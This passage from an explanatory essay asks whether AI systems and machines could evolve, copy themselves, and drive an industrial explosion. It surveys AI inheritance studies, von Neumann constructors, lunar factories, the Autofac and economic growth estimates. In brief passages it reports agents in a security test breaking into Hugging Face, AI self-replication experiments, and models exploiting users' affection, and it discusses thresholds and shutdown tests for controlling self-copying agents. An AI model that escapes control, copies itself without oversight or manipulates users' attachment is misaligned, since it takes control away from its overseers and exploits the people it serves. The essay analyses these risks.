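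This seems to conflict with their April article, which said that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. But "full" self-replication may require more than the experiments test. In an experiment, a system succeeds when a working copy starts on another machine. In the outside world, a copy would also need someone or something to keep paying for its computing power, and it would have to avoid deletion long enough to make more copies. The April article says people still maintain AI.

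Size is another obstacle. The most capable models need expensive specialised hardware, and people would probably notice if one started using a lot of it. Small models can run almost anywhere but are less capable. They keep improving, however, so this obstacle may not last.

An AI system can also escape control without evolving. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay argued that the incident had erased the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The incident does weaken Boudry's claim that AI has been under total domestication for its entire existence. But the attack the reader describes lasted a weekend, and evolution would need many generations of copies with inherited differences.

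### Inheritance and variation

There is good evidence that AI models inherit traits, although people do nearly all the copying. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many descend from other models on the site, meaning that someone trained an existing model further for a new purpose. The researchers compared the models' descriptions and other recorded traits, and found that models in the same family resembled one another.

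But the pattern differed from ordinary asexual reproduction. Laufer and colleagues found that models resembled their siblings more than their parent, the opposite of what small, random changes should produce. They concluded that changes were fast and went in particular directions, so siblings tended to change in the same way. For example, models tended to move towards English only and towards more permissive licences, often against the terms of the original licence. The finding supports Boudry and Friederich, who expected deliberate changes to make AI evolution less Darwinian. It also gives some support to Müller and colleagues, because no single person planned these directions.

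AI developers don't always know which traits they are passing from one model to another. In another study from 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked only when both models started from the same base model. Developers often train models on text that other models have written, so a trait could spread this way without anyone selecting it.

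Variation is a harder requirement to meet for AI that copies itself. Cells occasionally make mistakes when they copy DNA, but computers usually copy files exactly. If a model made a million perfect copies of itself, none would be better than the original. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without mutating. They object that Hendrycks doesn't say where the variation in AI would come from.

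Agents that change themselves as they work are one possible source of variation. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) gives the example of Continual Harness, in which an agent can revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. If such an agent could also copy itself, each copy could develop differently and pass its changes on, so random mutation would be unnecessary. But many self-made changes would probably be harmful, as some were in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and no researcher would be keeping an archive of working versions for a feral agent.

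### Selection

Companies now select which AI models to train further and release, and customers select which ones to use. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, says that selection during development acts on the parts and methods of AI systems, not on whole systems that have to survive.

Still, a model's traits can affect its survival in ways its makers didn't intend. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model. Within days the company brought it back for paying customers. This fits Müller and colleagues' concern that language models can exploit people's desire for affection. But there was no population of GPT-4o variants in which the more lovable ones multiplied, and users' affection kept the model in ChatGPT for only about six more months, until OpenAI removed it in February 2026.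 Boudry would call this domestication, correctly, since the company decided both to bring the model back and to remove it.

The ecosystem scenario requires AI variants that spread outside a laboratory because of their inherited differences, without a person choosing them. Researchers have documented no such case. Each of Lewontin's conditions for evolution holds for some AI systems today, but in every well-documented example a person supplies at least one of them, usually the copying or the selection.

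### Thresholds

Rana and Singh think the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to regulate unless someone can measure when a system is moving from one to the other. They propose that regulators assess five properties of an AI system together with the tools around it:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, code or other features persist and pass to those instances
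- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting its code or merging with other models
- whether anything selects among the variants, including rewards, popularity, or success at avoiding deletion
- whether it can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or institutions

An ordinary safety test of a single model could miss all of this, because a harmless model might become part of an agent that copies and modifies itself. Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and models. They would let developers release an agent only if it couldn't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and had passed tests of whether people could shut it down.

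Most of these thresholds prohibit a behavior rather than measure it. It would be useful to add the average number of surviving copies that each copy produces. Below 1, a self-replicating population dies out, and above 1 it grows, as the neutron count did in Fermi's reactor. This number would be difficult to measure in a laboratory because it depends on how quickly defenders outside it find and delete the copies.

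Müller and colleagues want people to have absolute, centralised control over AI reproduction. That would be possible in principle for models that run only on a company's own computers. It is too late for models whose weights the public has already downloaded, because nobody can recall those copies.

### Evolving together

All these arguments treat people and AI as separate, but evolution has sometimes combined separate organisms into one. Complex cells arose when one microbe came to live inside another, and the two now reproduce together. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that people and AI may similarly become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* quotes them as saying that AI would then be "a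 core architectural element of an emerging collective individual".

For this to work, particular people and particular AI systems would have to reproduce together. In an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey considered what might happen if parents passed copies of their AI devices to their children. A family whose device gave good advice might have more surviving children, and the device would spread with them. Families don't have their own AI lineages at present, because people switch between AI services and companies update millions of users' systems at once.

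The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) mentions people's growing dependence on AI as an early sign of the two merging. Dependence can grow within a few years, but natural selection on human families would take many generations of about 25 years each, during which AI could change thousands of times. If people and AI do merge, selection on the pair would be far too slow to explain a singularity in this century.

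## What a machine needs in order to copy itself

A program can copy itself by duplicating a file, but a machine has to build its copy out of matter. Butler couldn't see how machines would do this, but John von Neumann worked out the logic in the late 1940s, and his scheme requires no intelligence. Nearly eighty years later, nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials, so the logic must leave out much of the difficulty.

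### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann began with a puzzle, as Freitas and Merkle recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and if machines can only build things simpler than themselves, each generation will be worse than the last. Yet plants and animals have descended from much simpler ancestors.

His answer was a machine with four components:

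- a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier, gives the new description to the new machine and switches it on
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

The machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier reproduces it as a string of symbols. Copying the description separately avoids an infinite regress. If the description had to cover the whole machine, it would have to include a description of itself, which would include another, and so on. The description doesn't need to include itself, because the copier gives the new machine a copy. Living cells similarly read DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide. Von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone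 knew the structure of DNA.

The scheme also explains how a machine can build something more complex than itself. Suppose the machine has 1,000 parts, and someone adds instructions for a 500-part solar panel to its description. The machine has no solar panel, but it can follow the instructions, so its offspring will have 1,500 parts. The offspring inherits the longer description, so its own offspring will have solar panels too. This works whether the new instructions come from a random error, an engineer or an AI. Von Neumann wanted to know how machines could evolve, but he died in 1957 before finishing the work.

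None of the components has to understand anything. In von Neumann's first version, the machine moves about in a sea of loose parts. It picks one up, checks whether the instructions call for it, and throws it back if they don't. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes it as working "without really understanding what it is doing". His second version exists only on a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete working design of this kind. Its machinery fills 6,329 squares, and the stored instructions that describe it fill 145,315. Stored instructions also make up most of a constructor that William Stevens simulated in an environment where parts move around and can't appear from nowhere. Of its 59,504 parts, 49,152 are memory.

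Freitas and Merkle concluded that replication is far simpler than intelligence. The shortest self-copying programs they knew of took between 16 and 808 bits, depending on the definition, while their lowest estimate of human memory was about 1.6 billion bits. They expected versatile replicators to arrive long before AI. Replicators also came first on Earth, perhaps 0.8 billion years after the planet formed, and human intelligence followed at least 3.5 billion years later.

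So far the opposite has happened, since AI systems now write software and prove theorems while self-copying factories exist only on paper. The comparison of bits was misleading because a short program can copy itself only on a computer that somebody else has built. Bacteria also have an advantage over factories because they build with molecules, and all glucose molecules are identical. A factory has to work with ore that varies and tools that wear out.

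### Closure

Whether a machine can copy itself depends on what it starts with, and copying is easy if the parts are complicated enough. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot to finish its copy. By 2004, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, researchers had built working replicators out of Lego. At the other extreme, a plant makes its copies from air, water, soil and sunlight.

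Engineers measure a system's ability to copy itself by its closure, the share of its own needs that it can supply. Closure of parts means that the system can make all its components, including, as the engineer Alex Ellery points out in *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), the tools that make them. Closure of materials means that it can extract every element it needs from its surroundings, and closure of energy means that it can power itself. Closure of control, which NASA's engineers called information closure, means that it can run all these processes without outside help.

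It isn't obvious that closure of parts is possible. A gear requires a gear cutter, the cutter requires hardened steel, and the steel requires a furnace, which has parts of its own. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that the length of the list depends on how many new kinds of part each kind adds. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds and each adds half a new kind on average, the list ends at 2,000. If each adds 0.9, it ends at 10,000, and if each adds one or more, it never ends. This average plays the same role as k in Fermi's reactor, except that the designer wants it to be below 1. The list must end, since the world economy makes all its own machines, but nobody knows the smallest set of machines that could do this.

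Materials get expensive towards the end of the list. NASA's engineers calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get everything it needed:

| What the factory consists of | Elements | Soil per kilogram of factory |
|---|---|---|
| A simplified lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
| The average mix of non-fuel materials Americans used | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The full mix of materials in American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

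In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for 90 per cent closure. The rest of the digging is for rare elements. A designer can do without them or import the last few per cent. Such imports are usually called "vitamins" because they are small but essential. They include computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space expected vitamins to make up 4 to 10 per cent of the mass.

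If vitamins make up 5 per cent of the machinery's mass, each ton of imports is enough for 20 tons of machinery. That is a large saving, but it doesn't produce exponential growth by itself. A 100-ton factory would need 5 tons of vitamins for each copy, so a supply of 50 tons a year would be enough for only ten new factories a year, however many already existed. For the number of factories to keep doubling, the annual supply of vitamins would have to double just as often.

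Ellery hopes to avoid importing chips by using vacuum tubes, the glass or ceramic devices that early computers used. He and the computer scientist A. E. Eiben write in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* that even a modest processor has 2,200 logic gates, and a modern computer has about 500 million. Tubes are so bulky that their machine would have to manage with small neural networks, each wired for one task. Their group had nearly finished 3D-printing an electric motor but had not yet made a vacuum tube.

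### Factories on the Moon and in the desert

NASA became interested in replication because it could speed up large projects. At a 1979 workshop, a group estimated how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon after landing 100 tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle report that the group's estimate was 6,000 years if the equipment made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made more equipment.

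The following summer, four members of a ten-week NASA study designed factories that could do this. In the best-known design, a 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon and unpacks itself. Some robots melt the soil into paving slabs, and others dig up more soil for a chemical plant. Casting and cutting machines turn the extracted metals and basalt into parts, which robots assemble under a roof of solar cells. The factory would be 120 metres across, use 1.7 megawatts and take one working year to build a copy. A working year in the study was two calendar years, presumably because the Sun sets on the Moon for two weeks every month. There would be about 500,000 factories after 20 working years and, at that rate, three billion after about 33, enough to cover the Moon.

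The factory's size and replication time were assumptions. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, and partly because NASA's head had already used the figure in public. It chose one year for similar reasons. The engineers then estimated the mass of each subsystem and got a total of 63 to 146 tons, a rough check on the assumption. They allowed only 7 tons for a plant to make computer chips. This looks very optimistic now that a single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs well over 100 tons, although the factory could have run on much simpler chips.

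The boldest assumption was that the seed's computer could schedule production, inspect and repair the machines, and respond to emergencies without human help. The engineers estimated that a full description of the factory and its site would take 272 billion bits, and thought existing or foreseeable computers could handle that much. They were right about the storage, since that is 34 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory card, but nobody in 1980 knew how to write the software. Some of the AI models that now control robot arms would also fit in 34 gigabytes.

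The team knew that control might be a problem. They suggested that workers on Earth could operate the robots remotely, or that people could live in the factory and help it reproduce. *Advanced automation for space missions*, a journal article with nearly the same title as the report, says that the study assessed the AI and machine technologies that engineers still had to develop. NASA's leadership changed in 1981, and the new leaders did not fund the plan.

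In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt designed a replicating system for deserts on Earth. It would consist of many robots, 10 to 30 centimetres long, running on electrified ceramic tracks between fixed manufacturing equipment and fields of solar cells. They called the machines auxons, from the Greek word for "grow". To keep closure simple, they chose ten common elements, including iron, silicon, aluminium and carbon, and described a high-temperature process for extracting them from ordinary desert soil. They didn't fully analyse how much of each material the system would need. Like the NASA engineers, they relied on robots that could cooperate for years, which no one had yet built.

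### Printers that print printer parts

RepRap has come much closer to practice because its goal is much more modest. The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005 to design a cheap 3D printer that could print parts for another. Not counting fasteners, the first model could make about half of its own parts, which were plastic pieces such as brackets and gears. It could not print its motors, circuit boards, steel rods, bearings or heated nozzle, and a person had to assemble it.

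The figure of one half overstates how much of itself RepRap can make, because it counts a plastic bracket and a motor as one part each. The parts it can't make are much harder to make than those it can. But owners can buy the harder parts from ordinary suppliers, so the printers have multiplied anyway. Prusa Research, a Czech company that grew out of the project, has used hundreds of its own printers to make parts for new ones. The company's growth still depends on customers, staff and factories that make motors.

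### Feynman's Autofac

The most detailed recent proposal for closing the gap uses metal and AI. Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes the Autofac, a 50-kilogram metal shed one metre across. It contains a small two-armed robot, a lathe, a milling machine, an oven for hardening steel, and equipment for making wire, sheet metal, screws and ball bearings. An AI system in a distant data centre would run it. People would supply a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and in about five weeks the Autofac would build a second shed, leaving a can of scrap. Each Autofac would make at least seven copies before wearing out.

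Feynman starts his estimate of the time with a full-size machine shop. He takes the price of all its machines, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as labour. This comes to about a year of work for one machinist, and a professional machinist he consulted agreed. He then makes three adjustments:

- The Autofac's machines are one fifth the usual size, so their tools have one fifth as far to move. This divides the time by five.
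- The robot works day and night, which divides it by four.
- The robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles it.

Making a copy would therefore take 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year. At that rate, one Autofac becomes about a thousand in a year and a billion in three years. The factor of 2 for the robot's clumsiness is a guess, and all these estimates depend on it. If the robot took ten times as long as a machinist, a copy would take six months, and there would be four Autofacs after a year instead of a thousand.

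By weight, the inputs are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including copper wire, abrasives, insulation and all the electronics. Feynman got these proportions by scaling down the American economy. He wants a group of Autofacs to build a steel mill and wind turbines, so that people would only have to supply a "starter pack" weighing about a kilogram.

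A billion Autofacs would need a billion one-kilogram packs. Half would have to arrive in the last five weeks, which is more than four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. At 3 kilowatts each, the machines would use almost as much electricity as the world now generates. Feynman hasn't worked out what building the turbines would take. He suggests one giant turbine for each group of Autofacs because, he says, output rises with the fifth power of height, so doubling the height would give 32 times as much electricity. A reader calculated that doubling the height would give only about five times as much.

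### The missing machinist

Feynman says that no one could build an Autofac before because the AI was missing, and the history of the idea supports him. In 1980 William Bradley, a consultant to NASA, designed a machine shop that could copy itself. As Freitas and Merkle report, he reasoned that when a shop can make every part of every machine in it, "if properly operated the entire shop can be replicated". Bradley wanted to replace the machinists who operated the shop with mobile robots he called factons, but no robot at the time could have done their work. His design also relied on computer chips supplied from outside.

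Much of a machinist's work is already automatic. Software can turn a drawing of a part into a sequence of tool movements, which the machine then follows. A person still has to clamp the metal in place, notice when something goes wrong and decide what to do. One reader had worked for a company that tried for more than a decade to automate its machining completely. Its robots could often run by themselves for six hours or more, but some needed frequent attention.

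Feynman thinks AI models that understand both images and language can now begin to fill this gap. They can do short tasks such as folding laundry, but he considers them poor at arithmetic, long plans and precise movement. He would give them calculators, planning software and the existing programs for controlling machine tools. The models could learn machining from books, from videos of machinists at work, and from people who explain what they are doing while operating an Autofac remotely. When a model got stuck, it would ask a person.

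Those requests would have to become very rare. If every Autofac sent one question a day, a thousand of them would keep a small team busy, but a billion would send a billion questions. Feynman therefore wants each answer to reach every Autofac, though he admits he isn't sure how to keep updating the model.

One reader argued that the Autofac had been technically possible for decades with remote human operators, but wouldn't pay. If so, AI isn't logically necessary for replication, but human labour would be an expensive substitute. Each 50-kilogram copy would take five weeks of continuous work, or 840 hours, which would cost 16,800 dollars at 20 dollars an hour. A billion Autofacs would need about four billion full-time operators. People could control the production of a few copies, but the number of operators would soon limit growth. The same limit applies to NASA's idea of controlling lunar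 factories from Earth.

AI would remove this limit only if the computers that run it also multiplied. In von Neumann's scheme, each machine carries its own controller and description. The Autofac gets most of its control from a data centre that it can't build, so closure of control depends on closure of parts.

### Chips, worn tools and alloys

Readers who knew about manufacturing raised several other objections. The most obvious is that an Autofac can't make chips. Feynman agrees and would import them, hoping that mass production would make the starter packs cheap. Importing chips is reasonable for the first million machines, since the world already has a chip industry, but by the billionth machine the whole system would grow only as fast as the industry adds chip factories.

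Another objection was that cutting tools wear out, and that modern ones use carbide, which the Autofac can't make. Feynman answered that machinists used to cut steel with hardened steel. The Autofac could soften a worn tool by heating it, cut a new edge and harden it again. The reader replied that the best tool steels contain uncommon metals, and that industry uses carbide because it saves money overall. Both are probably right. Steel tools would work, but they would cut more slowly, so each copy would take longer to make.

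Industry also uses a huge number of alloys. Feynman thought he could manage with three: one for motor cores, cast iron for frames, and a hardenable steel for everything else, though he was unsure about the last. A reader pointed out that the alloy he chose for the cores is for permanent magnets. Cores are usually made of thin insulated sheets of a special steel. An Autofac could import that steel, but the mistake shows how easily a short list of materials can leave something out.

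Copies might also become less precise. If an Autofac makes a slightly inaccurate lathe, that lathe will make inaccurate parts for the next one. Feynman replied that toolmakers solved this problem between about 1750 and 1840, when they learned to make precise tools with less precise ones. The Autofac would have to apply these methods in every generation. This answer is convincing because no industry could have reached its present precision without these methods.

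The economic objection is harder to answer. One reader argued that the whole economy already reproduces itself, and that specialists chose carbide, plastics and hundreds of alloys because they were cheaper. A machine that avoids these materials should therefore be less efficient than the economy it imitates. Feynman replied that he is aiming for the shortest replication time, not efficiency, as long as the output is worth more than the inputs. A wasteful machine that doubles every five weeks would overtake an efficient economy that doubles every 20 years, provided that its imports can grow as fast as it does.

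### A better shape for a living replicator

Computers have already improved one very unusual physical replicator. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard took cells from frog embryos and let them form round clusters of about 3,000 cells, which swam by beating tiny hairs. In a dish of loose cells, the clusters pushed the cells into piles. In about five days, the larger piles became swimming clusters, which could make piles of their own if the researchers supplied fresh cells.

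The round clusters replicated for at most two generations. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm, which varied the shape of simulated clusters and kept those that made the most successful piles. This produced a C shape, which gathers cells somewhat as a snowplough gathers snow. Real clusters cut into that shape replicated for up to four generations.

The algorithm worked by variation and selection and required no knowledge of frogs, although news reports described this as AI designing a replicator. People supplied that knowledge when they built the simulation, which could test a shape far faster than an experiment in a dish could. Evolution and human intelligence therefore improved the replicator together.

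The offspring were round even when the parent was C-shaped, because the parent had no description of its shape to copy and so couldn't pass the improvement on. Its parts were also living cells, which already do most of what an organism has to do. In this respect the clusters are closer to the robot with the missing fuse than to a lunar factory.

### Copying without improvement

Machines that do pass on a description could evolve if they sometimes copied it wrongly and some of the errors helped. Engineers can prevent this. Suppose a lunar factory's description has 272 billion bits and the copier gets one bit in 100 million wrong, which is about the error rate for human DNA. Each copy would then have about 2,700 errors. But Bradley suggested comparing several copies of the program to find mistakes. If the errors are independent, letting the copies vote on each bit makes a large difference:

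| Copies that vote on each bit | Chance that a bit is wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 2,700 per factory |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | one per 12,000 factories |
| 5 | 10⁻²³ | one per 370 billion factories |

With five copies, the three billion factories that would cover the Moon would probably all have the same description.

Ellery and Eiben recommend error correction of this kind because they fear that self-copying machines could evolve out of control. They also recommend limiting the number of generations and supplying salt from Earth, a vitamin that their lunar machines would need and could not find on the Moon. Withholding the salt would stop replication. They concede that error correction may only slow evolution, since some error will eventually get through if the population keeps growing.

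Even uncorrected errors don't guarantee evolution. Ellery and Eiben mention experiments in Avida in which any mutation would stop some programs from replicating. Freitas and Merkle suggest deliberately making real machines this brittle. Von Neumann preferred descriptions that list the steps for building a machine, like a recipe, because one small change to a recipe can alter the whole result in a coherent way. If a recipe repeats the instructions for a leg six times, changing the six to an eight produces a machine with eight legs. A blueprint that specifies every bolt would need hundreds of coordinated changes to do the same. Freitas and Merkle therefore point out that blueprints are safer. They also quote the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought building a replicator that could evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

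Error correction protects only the description. Worn tools could still make each generation less precise, as Feynman's readers feared, but changes inherited this way are more likely to ruin a machine than improve it.

If copying is perfect, any acceleration has to come from redesign. Suppose a factory takes a year to build its first copy, and engineers then cut the build time by 10 per cent with each generation. The doublings take 1 year, 0.9 years, 0.81 years and so on, and all of them together would fit into ten years. After 22 redesigns, a copy would take about five weeks, Feynman's estimate for the Autofac. The NASA team expected people on Earth to send its factories improved designs, which could reach all of them at once, like a software update.

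RepRap has already changed in this way. Bowyer's team published its designs, and users altered them and shared the results. In 2010 Josef Průša simplified the second model to make it easier to print and assemble, and his version spread widely. The project's designs have varied and competed much as organisms do, but the variations that spread came from people editing the files rather than from printing errors.

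## How AI could complete the replication of industry, and how fast it would grow

The world economy already makes all its own machines, but it needs billions of workers to do so. If AI systems and robots did all of that work, industry as a whole would be a self-replicating machine, without anyone having to fit a complete set of tools into a shed like the Autofac. Its growth would depend on how fast factories can build more factories. This could lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows at an accelerating rate.

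### People, robots, then nanotechnology

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note, and its figures are quick estimates.

At first, people would still do the physical work, but AI would direct them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch what they do, give advice and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, for three reasons:

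- Advice could make the average worker about twice as productive, which is roughly how good the best workers in a firm are now.
- Better planning could make the average firm about three times as productive, like today's top firms.
- Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers.

These factors multiply to 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds down. According to its summary, the increase should take only a few years.

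The tenfold estimate is probably too high. A top firm may owe part of its lead to better workers, so the first two factors overlap. Extra workers also need extra machines. In the production function that Erdil and Besiroglu use, twice as many workers with the same machines produce only about 1.6 times as much. Manual workers also far outnumber office workers in most of the world, so there aren't enough office workers to double the manual workforce. Still, this stage needs no new robots, so it could start early.

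Robots would then replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect a network of factories to copy itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than any single robot copying itself. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. They estimate that a doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

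They reach this figure in two ways. The first compares the value of what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could in principle duplicate itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average worker would do work worth 240,000 dollars a year, so a 100,000-dollar robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years to allow for building the robot factories. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose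 salaries are part of a robot's price, though elsewhere in the same appendix they write "a few years". The agreement between the two methods isn't very strong evidence, since both depend on guesses about how much AI would help.

In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the stock of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Bacteria reproduce even faster, but may be too simple to rebuild an economy.

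These animals are a weak guide to machines, because they eat food that other organisms have made. Duckweed is a better example, since it can double in a few days on sunlight, water and dissolved minerals, but it makes only more duckweed. Animals also don't set a speed limit, because evolution didn't select for the fastest doubling that physics allows. A doubling time of days or weeks is much more speculative than one of a year.

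### Before or after an intelligence explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work, and people have left far more records of how they do office work. Software also avoids physical complications such as slippery floors.

Industry's feedback loop is also slower than AI's. A company can run millions of copies of a capable AI system almost as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to double.

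Events so far fit this order, since AI already writes much of the software at AI companies but does little physical work. But the order could be different if robots need only human-level AI. Many existing machines could do more with better software. For example, a carmaker whose cars have cameras and internet connections could make millions of them driverless with one update, if it had a program that drove well enough.

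The two explosions might also depend on each other. If AI research runs short of chips and electricity, it will have to wait for industry to supply more. In Forethought's recorded conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for a self-improving loop is stronger for industry than for software. One reason may be that a second identical factory doubles output, while copying an AI system doesn't make either copy smarter.

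A superintelligent AI might instead skip ordinary robots and develop nanotechnology or engineered organisms. It would need to do this with very few experiments, and Kevin Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it could.

Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes several loops running at once. AI helps with AI research, the money it earns pays for more computers, and robots build other robots, which he thought was not "that far off". He imagines people making the first million humanoids "the old-fashioned way". The robots then run the whole supply chain, from mines to trucks to factories, and build more robots, chip factories and data centres.

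Altman doesn't explain why a million robots would be enough. Working around the clock, they would put in about as many hours as 4.4 million people, roughly a third of the number who work in American manufacturing alone. That might be enough to start the loop but not to run an entire supply chain.

### Binder's estimate

The most detailed estimate of the speed comes from Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if AI did all the work but technology otherwise stayed the same. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s.

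To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose an economy has a single industry that produces 100 units of output a year and uses up half as inputs. Its machines and buildings are worth 70 units, or 0.7 years of output. The remaining 50 units of output can become new machines and buildings, so capital grows by 50/70, or 71 per cent, a year. If this growth compounds continuously, output doubles in about a year. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, growth falls to 61 per cent a year and output doubles in about 13.5 months.

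People now consume about four fifths of what they produce, so in the example they would take 40 of the 50 spare units. Another 7 would replace worn-out capital, leaving only 3 for growth of about 4 per cent a year. Investing much more would make sense only if companies could also build workers for the extra factories.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) does the same calculation for 398 industries. In simplified notation, it solves the equation:

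x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

Here x lists how much each industry produces. The table A gives the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, D gives the capital that wears out, and K gives the capital it needs. The last term is the new capital required to grow at rate g. Von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying constructor, worked out how to find the mix of industries that maximizes g.

In the American economy, that mix would contain far more heavy industry than today. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Robots would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Binder then adds costs and delays one by one. The table gives the doubling time in years after each addition:

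| What the estimate includes | Today's working hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The doubling time of about a year applies when factories run day and night and reinvest all their output. If people consume some of that output, two or three years is more realistic. That is still much faster than today's world economy, which takes about two decades to double its output.

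Binder's method gives similar results for other rich countries. Applied to less detailed tables, it gives doubling times with free labour that range from 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable.

The estimate depends on machine labour being cheap. If a robot costs 30,000 dollars and replaces workers who cost 30 dollars an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks of continuous work. Binder claims that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in his own tables it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours. The computing power needed to match a brain is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, though the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

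The economy would also need time to change its mix of industries. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026) starts from today's American economy and finds that energy production would double in about four years and again in about two more. Machinery and metals could double within months because they are small industries compared with what rapid growth would need, but power stations are already a large part of the economy and expensive to add. The four years begin only when AI can do every job, and the model assumes a planner who invests for growth from the first day.

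An online reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. This criticism is fair, and Binder partly agrees. He treats forecasts of slow growth as predictions that full automation won't happen, and grants that they may be right.

### From steady doubling to acceleration

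Output that doubled every year would grow exponentially, but its growth rate would stay constant. For the growth rate to rise, each generation of factories must copy itself faster than the last.

Learning curves are the usual reason to expect this. As an industry makes more of something, it finds cheaper ways to make it. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, notes that the cost of solar energy fell by 20 per cent with every doubling of production, and that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, three doublings would cut the cost roughly in half, and ten would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000.

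Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots and the factories needed to make them multiply twice as fast when they cost half as much to make. In most of the industries they list, costs halved after one to ten doublings, and they expect robot costs to halve after one to five. Their figure for the economy as a whole is three. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on, all the doublings together take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

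| Doublings | Time for each | Years since the start | Size compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 13 to 15 | 3 weeks | 5.81 | 33,000 times |
| 28 to 30 | 17 hours | 5.99 | 1 billion times |

In the growth equation, this corresponds to an e of about 1/3. Physical limits must end the series before year six. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power a hundred trillion humanoid robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive, if each robot used as much energy as a human body. The world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when they wrote, so about 30 doublings would reach that limit.

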